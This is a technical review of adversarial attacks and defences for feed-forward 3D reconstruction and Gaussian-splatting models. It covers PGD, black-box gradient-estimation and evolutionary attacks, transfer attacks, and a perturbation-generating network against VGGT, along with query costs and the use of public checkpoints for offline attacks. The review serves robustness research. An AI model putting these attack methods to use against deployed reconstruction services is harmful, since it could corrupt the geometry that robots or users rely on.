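# Robustness of feed-forward 3D reconstruction from sparse views, and the defences available for it

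## How feed-forward reconstruction works, and what counts as an attack or a defence

Three-dimensional reconstruction recovers the shape of a scene, and often its appearance, from photographs. The older method, per-scene optimisation, adjusts a 3D model of a single scene step by step until the model reproduces the photographs. Feed-forward reconstruction instead uses a neural network, trained once on many scenes, to predict a 3D scene from new photographs in a single pass, often in a fraction of a second. It can work from sparse views, meaning a small number of images and often just two, and some models do not need to be given the camera positions.

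A feed-forward reconstruction network is a learned function from pixels to geometry. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, well-chosen changes to an image can make a learned image classifier give almost any answer. How well such changes work against a reconstruction network depends on what the network computes and how.

### Fitting a scene, or predicting it

The classical pipeline starts with structure-from-motion, which finds distinctive points, matches them between photographs, and solves for each camera's position and orientation (its pose) together with a sparse cloud of 3D points. Multi-view stereo then uses the poses to estimate a depth for every pixel. Each stage inherits the errors of the one before, and blank walls, shiny surfaces or widely spaced cameras can break the pipeline (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction*).

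Many applications want new pictures of the scene as well as its geometry. For these, 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) has become the dominant representation since *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) introduced it. A scene becomes a large set of semi-transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a shape and orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can vary with the direction of view. To colour a pixel, the renderer takes the Gaussians that cover it, from front to back, and blends them:

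$$C=\sum_j c_j\,\alpha_j\prod_{l<j}(1-\alpha_l)$$

Here $c_j$ is the colour of Gaussian $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its opacity, and the product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. The sum is fast enough to compute that high-definition views can be rendered at 30 frames a second or more. It is also differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change to any Gaussian would change the picture.

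Per-scene optimisation relies on that property. The program renders the scene from a known camera, compares the result with the real photograph, adjusts every Gaussian to reduce the difference, and repeats. According to Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *No Pose, No Problem*, this usually takes minutes to hours per scene and perhaps hundreds of photographs. Two photographs are too few for this procedure, because many different scenes would produce the same pair.

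A feed-forward model fills that gap with regularities learned from other scenes. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these models. It takes two photographs and uses the same encoder to split each one into patches and convert every patch into a vector. Two decoders, one per photograph, then process the vectors, and at every layer each decoder also draws on the vectors of the other. This exchange lets the network relate a window frame in one photograph to the same frame in the other. For each photograph, the model outputs a point map, which gives a 3D coordinate for every pixel, and a confidence map, which scores how far each coordinate can be trusted.

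Both point maps use the first camera's coordinate system. The points from the second photograph are therefore already aligned with those from the first, and a short calculation recovers the second camera's pose from them. The overall scale stays unknown, so a doll's house and a real house can give the same output.

DUSt3R learns the laws of perspective from training data in which they always hold, but it does not enforce them. Wang and colleagues note that its point maps need not match any physically possible camera. A structure-from-motion program can discard matches that contradict its geometric model. DUSt3R has no such step in its forward pass, so an unusual input can produce an impossible scene without raising an error.

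The confidence map does not fill that role either, at least not by construction. During training each pixel contributes

$$C_i\,\ell_i-\alpha\log C_i$$

to the loss, where $\ell_i$ is the error of the predicted point, $C_i$ the confidence and $\alpha$ a constant. Low confidence discounts the error but costs something through the logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero gives $C_i=\alpha/\ell_i$, so confidence tends towards the inverse of the error that the network has learned to expect. It is a statistical habit formed on clean images, and the network computes it from the same pixels that an attacker may have altered.

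A network that predicts points becomes a splatting model when its output stage is replaced with one that predicts a full set of Gaussian parameters. It typically predicts one Gaussian per input pixel, so two images of 256 × 256 pixels yield 131,072 Gaussians, which can be rendered from any viewpoint.

### The models behind the evidence

DUSt3R processes images in pairs, so for a larger collection it runs on many pairs and then aligns the results in a separate optimisation. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the alignment step. Its network takes one to hundreds of images, alternates between attention within each image and attention across all of them, and outputs camera parameters, depth maps and point maps together. It takes about 0.2 seconds for ten images, compared with about 7 seconds for DUSt3R including alignment.

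*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to VGGT that outputs only cameras and depth, with a confidence value per pixel. The point map is then computed by projecting each depth outwards from its camera. The model was trained on more than 15 times as much annotated data as VGGT, and also on 18 million unlabelled videos with random blur, colour shifts and masked patches. Training with these alterations might well help with poor photographs, but it is not training against an attacker. Because VGGT-Ω does not predict a separate point map, users lose a check that VGGT allows, which is to look for disagreement between the predicted point map and the one implied by the predicted depth and cameras.

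Splatting models differ in whether they need the camera poses. Among those that do, *pixelSplat* (Charatan, Li and colleagues, 2023) was the first to predict Gaussians from a single pair of images. For each pixel, it predicts a probability for every depth in a range, then draws the Gaussian's position from that distribution. *MVSplat* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces much of this guesswork with explicit matching. For each of 128 candidate depths, it uses the known poses to warp the features of one image onto the other and records how well they agree. Good agreement suggests a surface at that depth. The resulting table is called a cost volume.

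Matching fails on surfaces with nothing to match, such as a white wall or a mirror. *DepthSplat* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds features from Depth Anything V2, a large network that estimates depth from single images. DepthSplat reconstructs a scene from 12 views in 0.6 seconds.

NoPoSplat (Ye and colleagues) is pose-free. It places the Gaussians of all views directly in the first camera's coordinate system, as DUSt3R does with points, and takes 0.015 seconds for two small images. It still requires each camera's intrinsics, chiefly the focal length. AnySplat (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) requires neither poses nor intrinsics. It predicts both along with the Gaussians, and it learned its geometry partly by imitating VGGT's outputs.

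Some of these models build on others. NoPoSplat started training from the weights of MASt3R, which builds on DUSt3R and, according to *Grounding Image Matching in 3D with MASt3R* (2024), adds a matching feature for every pixel. *ViewSplat* (2026) mentions newer pose-free systems that build on MASt3R or VGGT. A flaw in one of these backbones could pass to several models built on it, although fine-tuning might remove it. Newer models also accept far more images. *AVSplat* (2026) cites a compression method that lets splatting models take more than 100 input views, while the main attack study on splatting used two.

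### Why pose-free models have one more thing to get wrong

A pose-known model takes camera parameters as input, separately from the images. In experiments, the dataset supplies these parameters, which structure-from-motion software computed from whole videos, so an attacker who alters the two input frames cannot change them. A service that estimated poses from the same few user photographs would lose that protection and would also be subject to the usual failures of pose estimation on sparse views.

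A pose-free model has to infer the cameras from the pixels. AnySplat does so openly. It predicts a depth $d$ for the pixel at position $u$, then places the Gaussian at

$$\mu=R\,(d\,K^{-1}u)+t$$

where $K$ holds the intrinsics, $R$ the rotation of the camera and $t$ its position. A mistake in $d$ moves one Gaussian. A mistake in $R$ or $t$ moves every Gaussian that came from that photograph, all together. An error of one degree in rotation shifts a wall five metres away by about nine centimetres, enough to give a door frame a visible double.

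Mild versions of this occur without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues found that small disagreements between predicted depths and cameras make the same surface appear in layers at slightly different distances, and they added a training loss to suppress them. Huang and Mikolajczyk, in *No Pose at All*, describe how the coupling can destabilise training, because bad poses corrupt the 3D points and the corrupted points make the next pose estimates worse.

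NoPoSplat has an advantage at this stage because it uses no explicit pose that could be wrong. The network must still infer how the second view relates to the first and how large the scene is. When Ye and colleagues withheld the camera intrinsics, average image quality fell from 25.0 to 23.5 dB, and they attribute the resulting blur to scale ambiguity.

The problem also affects measurement. Since two photographs fit many scenes, a pose-free model can return a good scene that is slightly offset from the one in the dataset. Ye and colleagues therefore adjust the test camera before scoring until the render matches the true photograph as closely as possible, while Jiang and colleagues rescale the camera positions. Under attack, the offset can be large. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw pose-free models render from a viewpoint far from the requested one. A low score can therefore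 result from a damaged scene or from an intact scene rendered from the wrong viewpoint. Realigning the camera before scoring would hide some of the damage, even though a misplaced scene could still make a robot miss an object it reaches for.

### What an attacker may change, and what an attacker knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker can alter, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. For attacks on input images, the usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108. The limit applies to each colour channel of each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every value in the image by the full ε.

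Blur, sensor noise and bad light have no such limit and often change pixels by much more, but they aren't chosen to make the model fail. Benchmarks of natural degradation measure how well a model handles this untargeted damage, whereas an attacker searches for the changes that harm its output most. Good performance on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence of robustness to attacks, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues claim that feed-forward models are highly robust because of their learned knowledge of scenes, but they mean robustness to blank walls and wide baselines, where the classical pipeline fails, rather than to adversarial perturbations.

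In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. This is realistic for research models, because the code of MVSplat, DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and VGGT is public, as are the trained weights of at least three of them. A black-box attacker can only submit images and inspect the results, usually over many queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another, which requires no queries to the target. In a backdoor attack, the attacker hides a behaviour in the weights before someone downloads them, and the behaviour appears only when an image contains a chosen trigger.

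The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Qiao and colleagues take from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t+\eta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, starting from the clean photograph.
- $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y$ is the result it ought to give. For a splatting model, $y$ can be a photograph that the render should match.
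- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient: for every pixel, the direction and strength with which a small change would raise the loss.
- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps the direction and discards the strength, so every pixel moves by the same amount, the step size $\eta$.
- $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. It pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

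Although the method is called projected gradient descent, each step increases the loss. In white-box tests, Qiao and colleagues used ε = 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 50 iterations. Four steps in one direction move a pixel to its limit, so most of the iterations go into working out which pixel values to raise and which to lower.

PGD requires every step from the pixels to the loss to be differentiable. A feed-forward splatting model meets this condition because training it on photographs requires the same thing.

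### Reading the scores

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the difference between two images in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it equals 20·log₁₀(255/RMSE), where RMSE is the root-mean-square error over all pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel by the full 8 units the budget allows, the RMSE is 8 and the PSNR is 20·log₁₀(255/8) ≈ 30.1 dB. Any photograph altered within the budget therefore has a PSNR of about 30 dB or higher relative to the original.

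Renders score lower even without interference. At 21 dB, the root-mean-square error is about 9% of the pixel range, which is typical of a recognisable picture with soft or misplaced detail. At 6.8 dB, it is about 46%. A score of 6.8 dB is barely above the 6 dB minimum that a plain mid-grey rectangle would score against any photograph, because mid-grey is never off by more than half the pixel range.

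PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, so a sharp image shifted slightly sideways can score worse than a blurred one in the right place. Studies therefore also report SSIM, which compares the structure of small patches, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS.

Absolute scores are hard to compare between studies. Chen and colleagues report 26.4 dB for MVSplat on RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos. Ye and colleagues measured 24.0 dB for the same model on the same dataset, using image pairs chosen to include many with little overlap. On the pairs with the least overlap, the model scored only 20.4 dB. The choice of test pairs alone can change the score by two decibels, so the useful measure in an attack experiment is the drop from the clean score within that experiment.

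Models that output geometry need other measures. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each predicted point to the nearest true point, does the same from the true points to the predicted ones, and then averages the two results. On DTU, a standard set of scanned objects, Wang and colleagues report 0.382 for VGGT and 1.741 for DUSt3R, where lower is better. For cameras they use AUC@30. At each angular threshold up to 30 degrees, this measure finds the share of image pairs whose rotation error is within the threshold and the share whose error in the direction of movement is within it, keeps the lower share, and averages over the thresholds. On RealEstate10K, VGGT scores 85.3 out of 100 and DUSt3R scores 67.7.

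### What counts as a defence

In adversarial training, a method such as PGD perturbs the training images at each step to increase the loss as much as the budget allows, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case image can be used to reduce the worst-case loss.

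Input purification filters or restores the images before or just after they enter the model, without changing the model itself. The filter has to remove the perturbation but keep the fine texture the network uses to match views, even though the two can look very similar. Ensembling combines or compares the outputs of several models, views or passes, in the hope that a perturbation made for one will not mislead the others in the same way.

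A defence that stops existing attacks may give no protection against an attacker who knows about it, so testing only against fixed perturbations is a much weaker test. If the defence is a differentiable filter, for instance, the attacker can treat filter and model as one function and run PGD through both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for every proposed defence to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. Such attacks are easy to run badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluations had tried to be adaptive. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and each attack had to be tuned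 to its target.

A defence is open if its method is published and anyone can obtain its code or weights. A filter described in a paper but never released is not open, and neither is a safeguard that a company mentions but keeps private. Outsiders can run the adaptive attack on an open defence. Real attackers can obtain the same material, so the adaptive result is the one that predicts how the defence will perform in use.

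## Attacks on models that render new views

Researchers attacked feed-forward models before splatting became the usual method, when most of these models were neural radiance fields. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that returns a density and a colour for any point in space. To render a pixel, the renderer samples points along the camera ray and blends their colours, with dense points hiding whatever lies behind them. An ordinary NeRF fits a single scene. A generalizable NeRF also takes in features from a few photographs of a new scene, called source views, so it can render that scene without further fitting. An attacker can disrupt the rendering by altering those photographs.

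### Attacks on generalizable NeRFs

*NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first attack of this kind and tested it on three generalizable NeRFs, IBRNet, GNT and MVSNeRF. The attack changes four source views by at most 8/255 per pixel value, which people barely notice. Over 500 gradient steps, it pushes the render of one chosen viewpoint away from the same model's render from clean photographs, so it needs no real photograph from that viewpoint. On LLFF, a standard set of real scenes, PSNR fell from 23.7 to 13.3 dB for IBRNet, from 23.7 to 14.3 dB for GNT and from 23.2 to 16.6 dB for MVSNeRF. Raising the limit to 32/255 lowered IBRNet's PSNR only a little further, to 11.5 dB.

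Adding source views did not make IBRNet more robust to the attack. With ten views instead of four, its clean score rose to 25.1 dB but its score under attack fell to 12.9 dB, so the loss grew from 10.4 to 12.3 dB. However, the attacker altered every view in both cases, and so had more pixels to alter with ten views.

To separate the damage done through densities from that done through colours, Fu and colleagues rendered scenes with densities from the attacked photographs and colours from the clean ones, then the reverse. For a scene of a room, IBRNet scored 28.7 dB with nothing attacked, 26.7 dB with only the colours attacked, 17.6 dB with only the densities attacked and 13.0 dB with both attacked. IBRNet blends pixels from the source views to make its colours, so small changes to those pixels can shift the colours only slightly. MVSNeRF predicts colours directly, and attacking them did nearly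 as much harm on average as attacking the densities.

A perturbation computed for one viewpoint lowered IBRNet's PSNR by only 0.4 dB at other viewpoints, probably because the rays from one camera cross only part of the scene. An extended attack, NeRFool+, optimised the perturbation over many interpolated viewpoints and added a loss that rewards wrong depth. It reduced IBRNet's PSNR to between 12 and 17 dB on the eight LLFF scenes. Feed-forward splatting makes it easier to attack many viewpoints at once, because the renderer draws every view from a single set of Gaussians and damage to that set can show up from any direction.

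In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) tried to make IBRNet render a believable false scene, which a user is less likely to notice than a ruined render. They edited the model's renders by hand to delete, reshape or add an object, then altered the source views over 1,000 steps to make the model produce the edited picture. With all ten source views altered, the renders matched the edited pictures at 24.7 dB on average over ten scenes. With two altered, the match was 19.8 dB, which they counted as a failure. Altering four gave a result between their thresholds for success and failure, and they conclude that an attacker generally needs to alter most of the views. That is little reassurance when views are sparse, since one altered photograph out of two is already half the input.

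Horváth and Józsa also tried patches, small squares in which the attacker may set pixels to any value. With 20 × 20 pixel patches in all ten views, the renders matched the edited pictures at 24.3 dB, and the patches could change distant parts of the render. However, each photograph had its own optimised patch, fixed at the centre of the image. A real sticker would look the same in every photograph and move across the image as the camera moved, so the experiment does not show that a physical attack would work.

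The last of the NeRF attacks, IL2-NeRF, is harder to interpret. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs* (Meng, Manicke and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the attack, describes it as limiting the perturbation's L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the change to each pixel value. On LLFF, IBRNet scored 21.9 dB under IL2-NeRF at a budget of 8, 13.9 at 128 and 12.2 at 256, compared with 12.6 in the paper's own run of NeRFool at 8/255 per value.

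If 256 were the L2 norm, measured in the same pixel units, it would allow a change of only about 0.6 levels per value when spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image, compared with NeRFool's 8. But the published pseudocode enforces the budget by clipping the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε, which looks like a limit on each value. Meng and colleagues do report L2 distances, but those compare the model's renders with real photographs and do not measure how much the attack altered its input. IL2-NeRF therefore confirms that a second attack can break these models, but not that a fainter one can.

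### Single-image Gaussian models

Qiao and colleagues present *AdvSplat* (2026) as the first systematic study of attacks on feed-forward splatting. This is true for models that reconstruct a scene from several photographs, but *Geometry Cloak* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2024) had already attacked models that build a Gaussian object from a single image. That attack was meant to protect artists' work. An artist would add a perturbation to a picture before publishing it, so that anyone who tried to turn the picture into 3D would get a badly distorted model.

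Song and colleagues mainly attacked Triplane Gaussian Splatting (TGS), which first predicts a point cloud from the image, then uses the points to look up the features it decodes into Gaussians. They compared three perturbations of equal strength on 1,030 scanned objects, scoring each result against the model's own output from the clean image. At ε = 8/255, random noise gave 20.7 dB. An attack on the image features did little more damage, at 19.8 dB, but an attack on the predicted point cloud did far more, at 12.9 dB. The point-cloud attack was almost as effective at a quarter of that strength, giving 13.1 dB at 2/255.

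Song and colleagues also used PGD to pull the point cloud towards the shape of a letter or digit, which then appeared when the object was viewed from a chosen side. They tested three objects on a second model, LGM, which also builds Gaussians from a single picture. Scores were between 28 and 31 dB with random noise and between 14 and 16 dB under the attack. So an attacker can steer the geometry that a feed-forward Gaussian model produces, as well as distort it, at least for single objects. For scenes, the closest equivalent is *GhostSplat*, in which Gao, Ding and colleagues altered the weights to plant chosen content in the renders.

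### White-box attacks on three splatting models

Qiao and colleagues attacked undefended versions of DepthSplat, which needs camera poses, and the pose-free models NoPoSplat and AnySplat. Each model received two photographs of a scene from RealEstate10K or DL3DV, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. The attacker had access to the weights and used 50 steps of PGD to change both photographs by up to 8/255. The table below gives the results. Its last two columns show DINO similarity, which compares the features that a large image network extracts from two pictures and stays near 1 as long as the pictures show recognisably the same content.

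| Dataset | Model | Clean PSNR (dB) | Attacked PSNR (dB) | Clean DINO | Attacked DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealEstate10K | DepthSplat | 21.09 | 6.82 | 0.930 | 0.370 |
| RealEstate10K | NoPoSplat | 22.50 | 8.82 | 0.938 | 0.598 |
| RealEstate10K | AnySplat | 18.94 | 10.20 | 0.938 | 0.450 |
| DL3DV | DepthSplat | 22.21 | 6.54 | 0.909 | 0.205 |
| DL3DV | NoPoSplat | 21.91 | 11.44 | 0.903 | 0.527 |
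| DL3DV | AnySplat | 19.34 | 14.43 | 0.923 | 0.849 |

Under attack, DepthSplat's renders score within a decibel of 6 dB PSNR, the lowest score a plain mid-grey image can get. AnySplat on DL3DV loses the least, 4.9 dB, and its DINO similarity hardly changes, so its renders still show something like the right scene. AnySplat also had the lowest clean scores, so its scores had less room to fall.

Clean scores differ between papers. For DepthSplat with two views, Xu and colleagues report up to 27.5 dB on RealEstate10K, about 6 dB more than Qiao and colleagues measured, and 19.3 dB on DL3DV, about 3 dB less. The two groups must have used different image pairs or prepared the images differently. Discrepancies of this size cannot account for a loss of 14 to 16 dB, but they make small differences between the models unreliable.

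DepthSplat lost the most quality on both datasets, even though it received correct poses that the attacker could not alter. This is surprising because a pose-free model has to infer the cameras from pixels the attacker controls, which should make it easier to attack. The reason may be that DepthSplat relies heavily on matching the two photographs. When Xu and colleagues removed the cost volume from their small version, quality fell by 3.6 dB, compared with 0.8 dB when they removed the features from single images. An attack that makes the same wall look different to the network in the two photographs would disrupt this matching. Nobody has tested this explanation, and comparing these three models cannot isolate the effect of pose because they also differ in size, training data and architecture.

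DepthSplat was the worst hit of the three splatting models even though it uses a cost volume. This also counts against a conjecture by Fu and colleagues, who attributed the relative robustness of MVSNeRF, an older model, to the accurate geometry it estimates from a cost volume.

For NoPoSplat and AnySplat, a low PSNR may come from a damaged scene or a shifted coordinate system, and the DINO scores help distinguish them. An intact scene seen from a slightly wrong position would keep most of its content, so its DINO similarity should stay high. On RealEstate10K the similarity fell to 0.598 and 0.450, which suggests that the attack damaged the scene or moved the camera very far. AnySplat's 0.849 on DL3DV is more consistent with an intact scene seen from a displaced camera. Measuring the error in AnySplat's predicted poses would show which explanation is correct for that model.

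### How the attack works without the weights

An attacker without access to the model's gradients has to learn by trial and error. Qiao and colleagues' black-box attack scores each attempt by comparing the render with the submitted photographs, so the attacker needs no other pictures of the scene.

A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values, and random changes to so many values mostly cancel out. Both versions of the attack therefore search a smaller space. They cut the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites each block as 64 coefficients per colour channel, which range from the block's average brightness, through slow gradients, to the finest checkerboard. The attack searches only the nine lowest-frequency coefficients in each channel, or 27 numbers per block. This gives 27,648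 numbers for the whole photograph, about a seventh of the original count.

One version estimates the gradient. It draws a random direction $u_m$ in the space of coefficients, takes a small step $\sigma$ forwards and an equal step backwards, and runs the model on both images. The difference in loss shows how steep the slope is along that direction. Averaging over $M$ directions gives

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[L(F+\sigma u_m)-L(F-\sigma u_m)\big]\,u_m$$

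where $F$ holds the current low-frequency coefficients. The program then converts the estimate back to pixels and takes an ordinary PGD step of 2/255. With $M=40$ directions in a space of 27,648 dimensions, each estimate is very rough, which helps to explain why the attack runs for 10,000 steps.

The other version is an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. It draws 40 candidate perturbations from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the model on each and ranks them by the damage they do. It then moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best 20, adjusts the spread and draws again. After the last round, the attack uses the centre as its perturbation.

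The two versions leave different traces in the image, which matters for defences. The evolutionary version adds a smooth pattern within each block and clips it to the budget, so nearly all of the change is low-frequency, and a filter that removes fine detail might leave much of it in place. The gradient version also searches among smooth patterns, but then keeps only the sign of the estimate at each pixel. This turns gentle slopes into sharp edges between +2 and −2, which adds back some high frequencies. A filter that stopped one version could therefore fail against the other. Neither algorithm includes the file compression that uploaded photographs often go through, so the algorithms alone don't show how compression would affect these attacks.

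LPIPS gives a direct comparison with the white-box attack on RealEstate10K (higher means more damage):

| Model | Clean | Gradient estimate | Evolutionary search | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 |

Against DepthSplat, the gradient estimate did almost as much harm as the true gradient. On DL3DV, it raised AnySplat from 0.285 to 0.502, close to the white-box result of 0.523. NoPoSplat was the exception on both datasets, where evolutionary search worked better than the gradient estimate but neither came near the white-box result. Qiao and colleagues suggest that training on two datasets gave NoPoSplat a larger capacity and made its gradients harder to estimate, but they did not test this.

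Qiao and colleagues inspected the Gaussians of two scenes after a black-box attack and saw drastic changes in colour and opacity. The opacity changes fit the earlier finding that density is the weak point, because opacity in splatting does roughly what density does in a NeRF, determining what hides what. The NeRF experiments might not lead one to expect the colour changes, but a plausible cause is that a splatting network outputs its colours directly, as MVSNeRF does, and lacks the protection that blending gave IBRNet.

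### What the queries would cost

The gradient version runs the model twice for each of 40 directions and repeats this 10,000 times, for a total of 800,000 passes. The evolutionary version runs it 40 times in each of 10,000 rounds, for a total of 400,000. Each search produces a perturbation for one pair of photographs, so a new scene requires a new search.

Someone with a copy of the model can run the queries fairly quickly. Xu and colleagues timed DepthSplat at 0.050 to 0.079 seconds per pass for two small images on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table shows how long the queries would take at that speed and at two rate limits that a service might set.

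| | Gradient estimate | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per scene | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| DepthSplat on one A100 | 11 to 18 hours | 6 to 9 hours |
| Service allowing one request per second | 9 days | 5 days |
| Service allowing 1,000 requests per day | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

At one cent per reconstruction, the attacker would pay $8,000 or $4,000 for each scene. The operator would also receive hundreds of thousands of almost identical image pairs, which simple logging should reveal. A daily limit on reconstructions that no ordinary customer would notice is therefore a serious obstacle to this attack as published.

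The number of queries is a weaker obstacle to black-box attacks in general, because Qiao and colleagues fixed the number of steps in advance and did not look for the smallest number that works. Their loss curves show that searching only the low frequencies does more damage for the same number of queries, in both versions, and there may be other ways to save queries. An attacker who needs only mild damage to the scene could also stop early. However, the researchers ran every query on their own machines and did not attack a commercial service, which might resize or crop uploads, or return only a video along a camera path it chooses.

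At 11 hours or more per scene, testing the gradient version on 100 scenes would occupy the study's four graphics cards for well over a week per model and dataset, unless large batches sped up the work. The black-box averages are therefore unlikely to include many scenes.

### Transfer, and why open weights matter

A transfer attack would avoid the queries. Qiao and colleagues tried every pairing of their three models on RealEstate10K. They left out DL3DV because the models preprocess its images differently, and a common format would have distorted the comparison. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, with LPIPS in brackets.

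| Model under attack | Clean | Perturbation from DepthSplat | From NoPoSplat | From AnySplat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 (0.228) | – | 20.32 (0.406) | 20.10 (0.294) |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 (0.165) | 22.36 (0.310) | – | 22.02 (0.265) |
| AnySplat | 18.94 (0.271) | 18.15 (0.440) | 17.86 (0.454) | – |

Transferred perturbations caused losses of at most 1.1 dB, whereas perturbations computed on the models themselves caused losses of 8.7 to 14.3 dB. Qiao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks are infeasible against feed-forward splatting, and add that the effect on the renders is hard to see.

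This evidence does not justify calling transfer between models "infeasible". LPIPS rose much more than PSNR fell. Under NoPoSplat's perturbation, DepthSplat's LPIPS rose from 0.228 to 0.406, about half the rise under the white-box attack. Part of that rise may be harmless, because a splatting model takes its colours from the photographs and may copy the added noise into the render. The transfer test did not include random noise of the same strength, a control that Song and colleagues used and that would have separated copied noise from damage to the reconstruction.

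The test also used the simplest form of the method, which computes each perturbation on a single source model. Attackers of image classifiers have long computed perturbations on several models together to make them transfer better. Each of the three models also drew on a different pretrained network. Models with the same backbone might share more weaknesses, but nobody has measured transfer between models that share one. Until someone does, the weak transfer is only a tentative argument for defences that compare several models.

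An attacker rarely needs to estimate gradients for models with public weights. *LoCoSplat* (2026), which introduces a newer splatting model, evaluates AnySplat from its released checkpoint and times all competing methods with their released code. An attacker can obtain the same files. Fifty white-box steps on a model like DepthSplat, each with one forward and one backward pass, should take well under a minute on an A100, compared with most of a day for estimating the gradient.

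Limiting requests gives little protection to a company that serves a public checkpoint through an interface, because an attacker who guesses which model the company uses can prepare the perturbation offline and submit it once. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on private data would change the weights, but it is unknown how much of the perturbation's effect would remain.

### How small a perturbation is enough

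Qiao and colleagues tested the two black-box attacks on DepthSplat at different budgets, using one scene from each dataset. The figures are PSNR in decibels.

| Budget ε | RealEstate10K, gradient estimate | RealEstate10K, evolutionary | DL3DV, gradient estimate | DL3DV, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 23.65 | 23.59 | 15.61 | 20.23 |
| 4/255 | 5.96 | 9.91 | 9.71 | 14.08 |
| 8/255 | 4.38 | 8.39 | 8.09 | 10.82 |
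| 16/255 | 7.20 | 7.54 | 8.01 | 9.49 |

In the RealEstate10K scene, render quality collapses between 2/255 and 4/255. At 2/255 the renders still score above DepthSplat's clean average for the dataset. The DL3DV scene declines more gradually, but its renders are already poor at 2/255 under the gradient estimate. One scene from each dataset is too few to show which pattern is typical, or whether other scenes and models have a threshold between 2/255 and 4/255. A white-box attacker would probably need a smaller perturbation, since the black-box methods only approximate the information the true gradient provides.

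In the bottom row for RealEstate10K, the renders got worse when the attacker's limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, even though PSNR rose from 4.38 to 7.20 dB. The attacked renders contained large black areas at 8/255 and were almost entirely white at 16/255. PSNR rose because the real scene contains many near-white pixels, which a blank white image matches better. SSIM was also misleading, rising from 0.050 to 0.325. LPIPS and DINO similarity did reflect the decline. LPIPS, for which higher is worse, rose from 0.663 to 0.851, and DINO similarity fell from 0.060 to 0.019.

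The measures also give conflicting results for the evolutionary attack on the same scene. At 8/255, the PSNR was 8.39 dB, which would normally mean a badly degraded image, but the DINO similarity was 0.908. A large error in brightness or colour would produce that combination if the scene remained recognisable. A defence that raised PSNR by a few decibels from such a low value might have restored the scene, or it might only have shifted the colours of an image that was still wrong.

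## Attacks on models that predict geometry and camera pose

Qiao and colleagues attacked models that render images. For DUSt3R and VGGT, which predict 3D coordinates and camera poses, the main evidence comes from two attacks. One adds a faint perturbation to every photograph, and the other places a printed disc under the object before it is photographed.

### A network that generates perturbations for VGGT

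PGD has to compute new perturbations from scratch for every set of photographs. Against VGGT this took 25 to 200 seconds per scene, too slow for a live camera feed. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a network called MVAP-G that takes in a set of photographs and outputs a perturbation for each of them in one pass, which takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

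Training the generator took about 20 days on one consumer graphics card. In that time, PGD at the speeds above could have attacked between 8,600 and 69,000 scenes, so the generator is worth training only for an attacker who has a great many scenes or can't wait for PGD to run. Its other advantage is that it runs without VGGT's weights, although training it requires them.

The training objective is short. If $\hat P$ is the set of 3D points that VGGT predicts from the altered photographs, training tries to make

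$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p\in\hat P}\lVert p\rVert_2$$

as small as possible. This is the average distance of the points from the origin, which in VGGT's coordinate system is the position of the first camera. A perfect attack would squeeze the whole scene into that one spot. A second term penalises visible changes, as measured by LPIPS, and changes larger than ε. When the trained generator runs, a final step clips its output to the budget.

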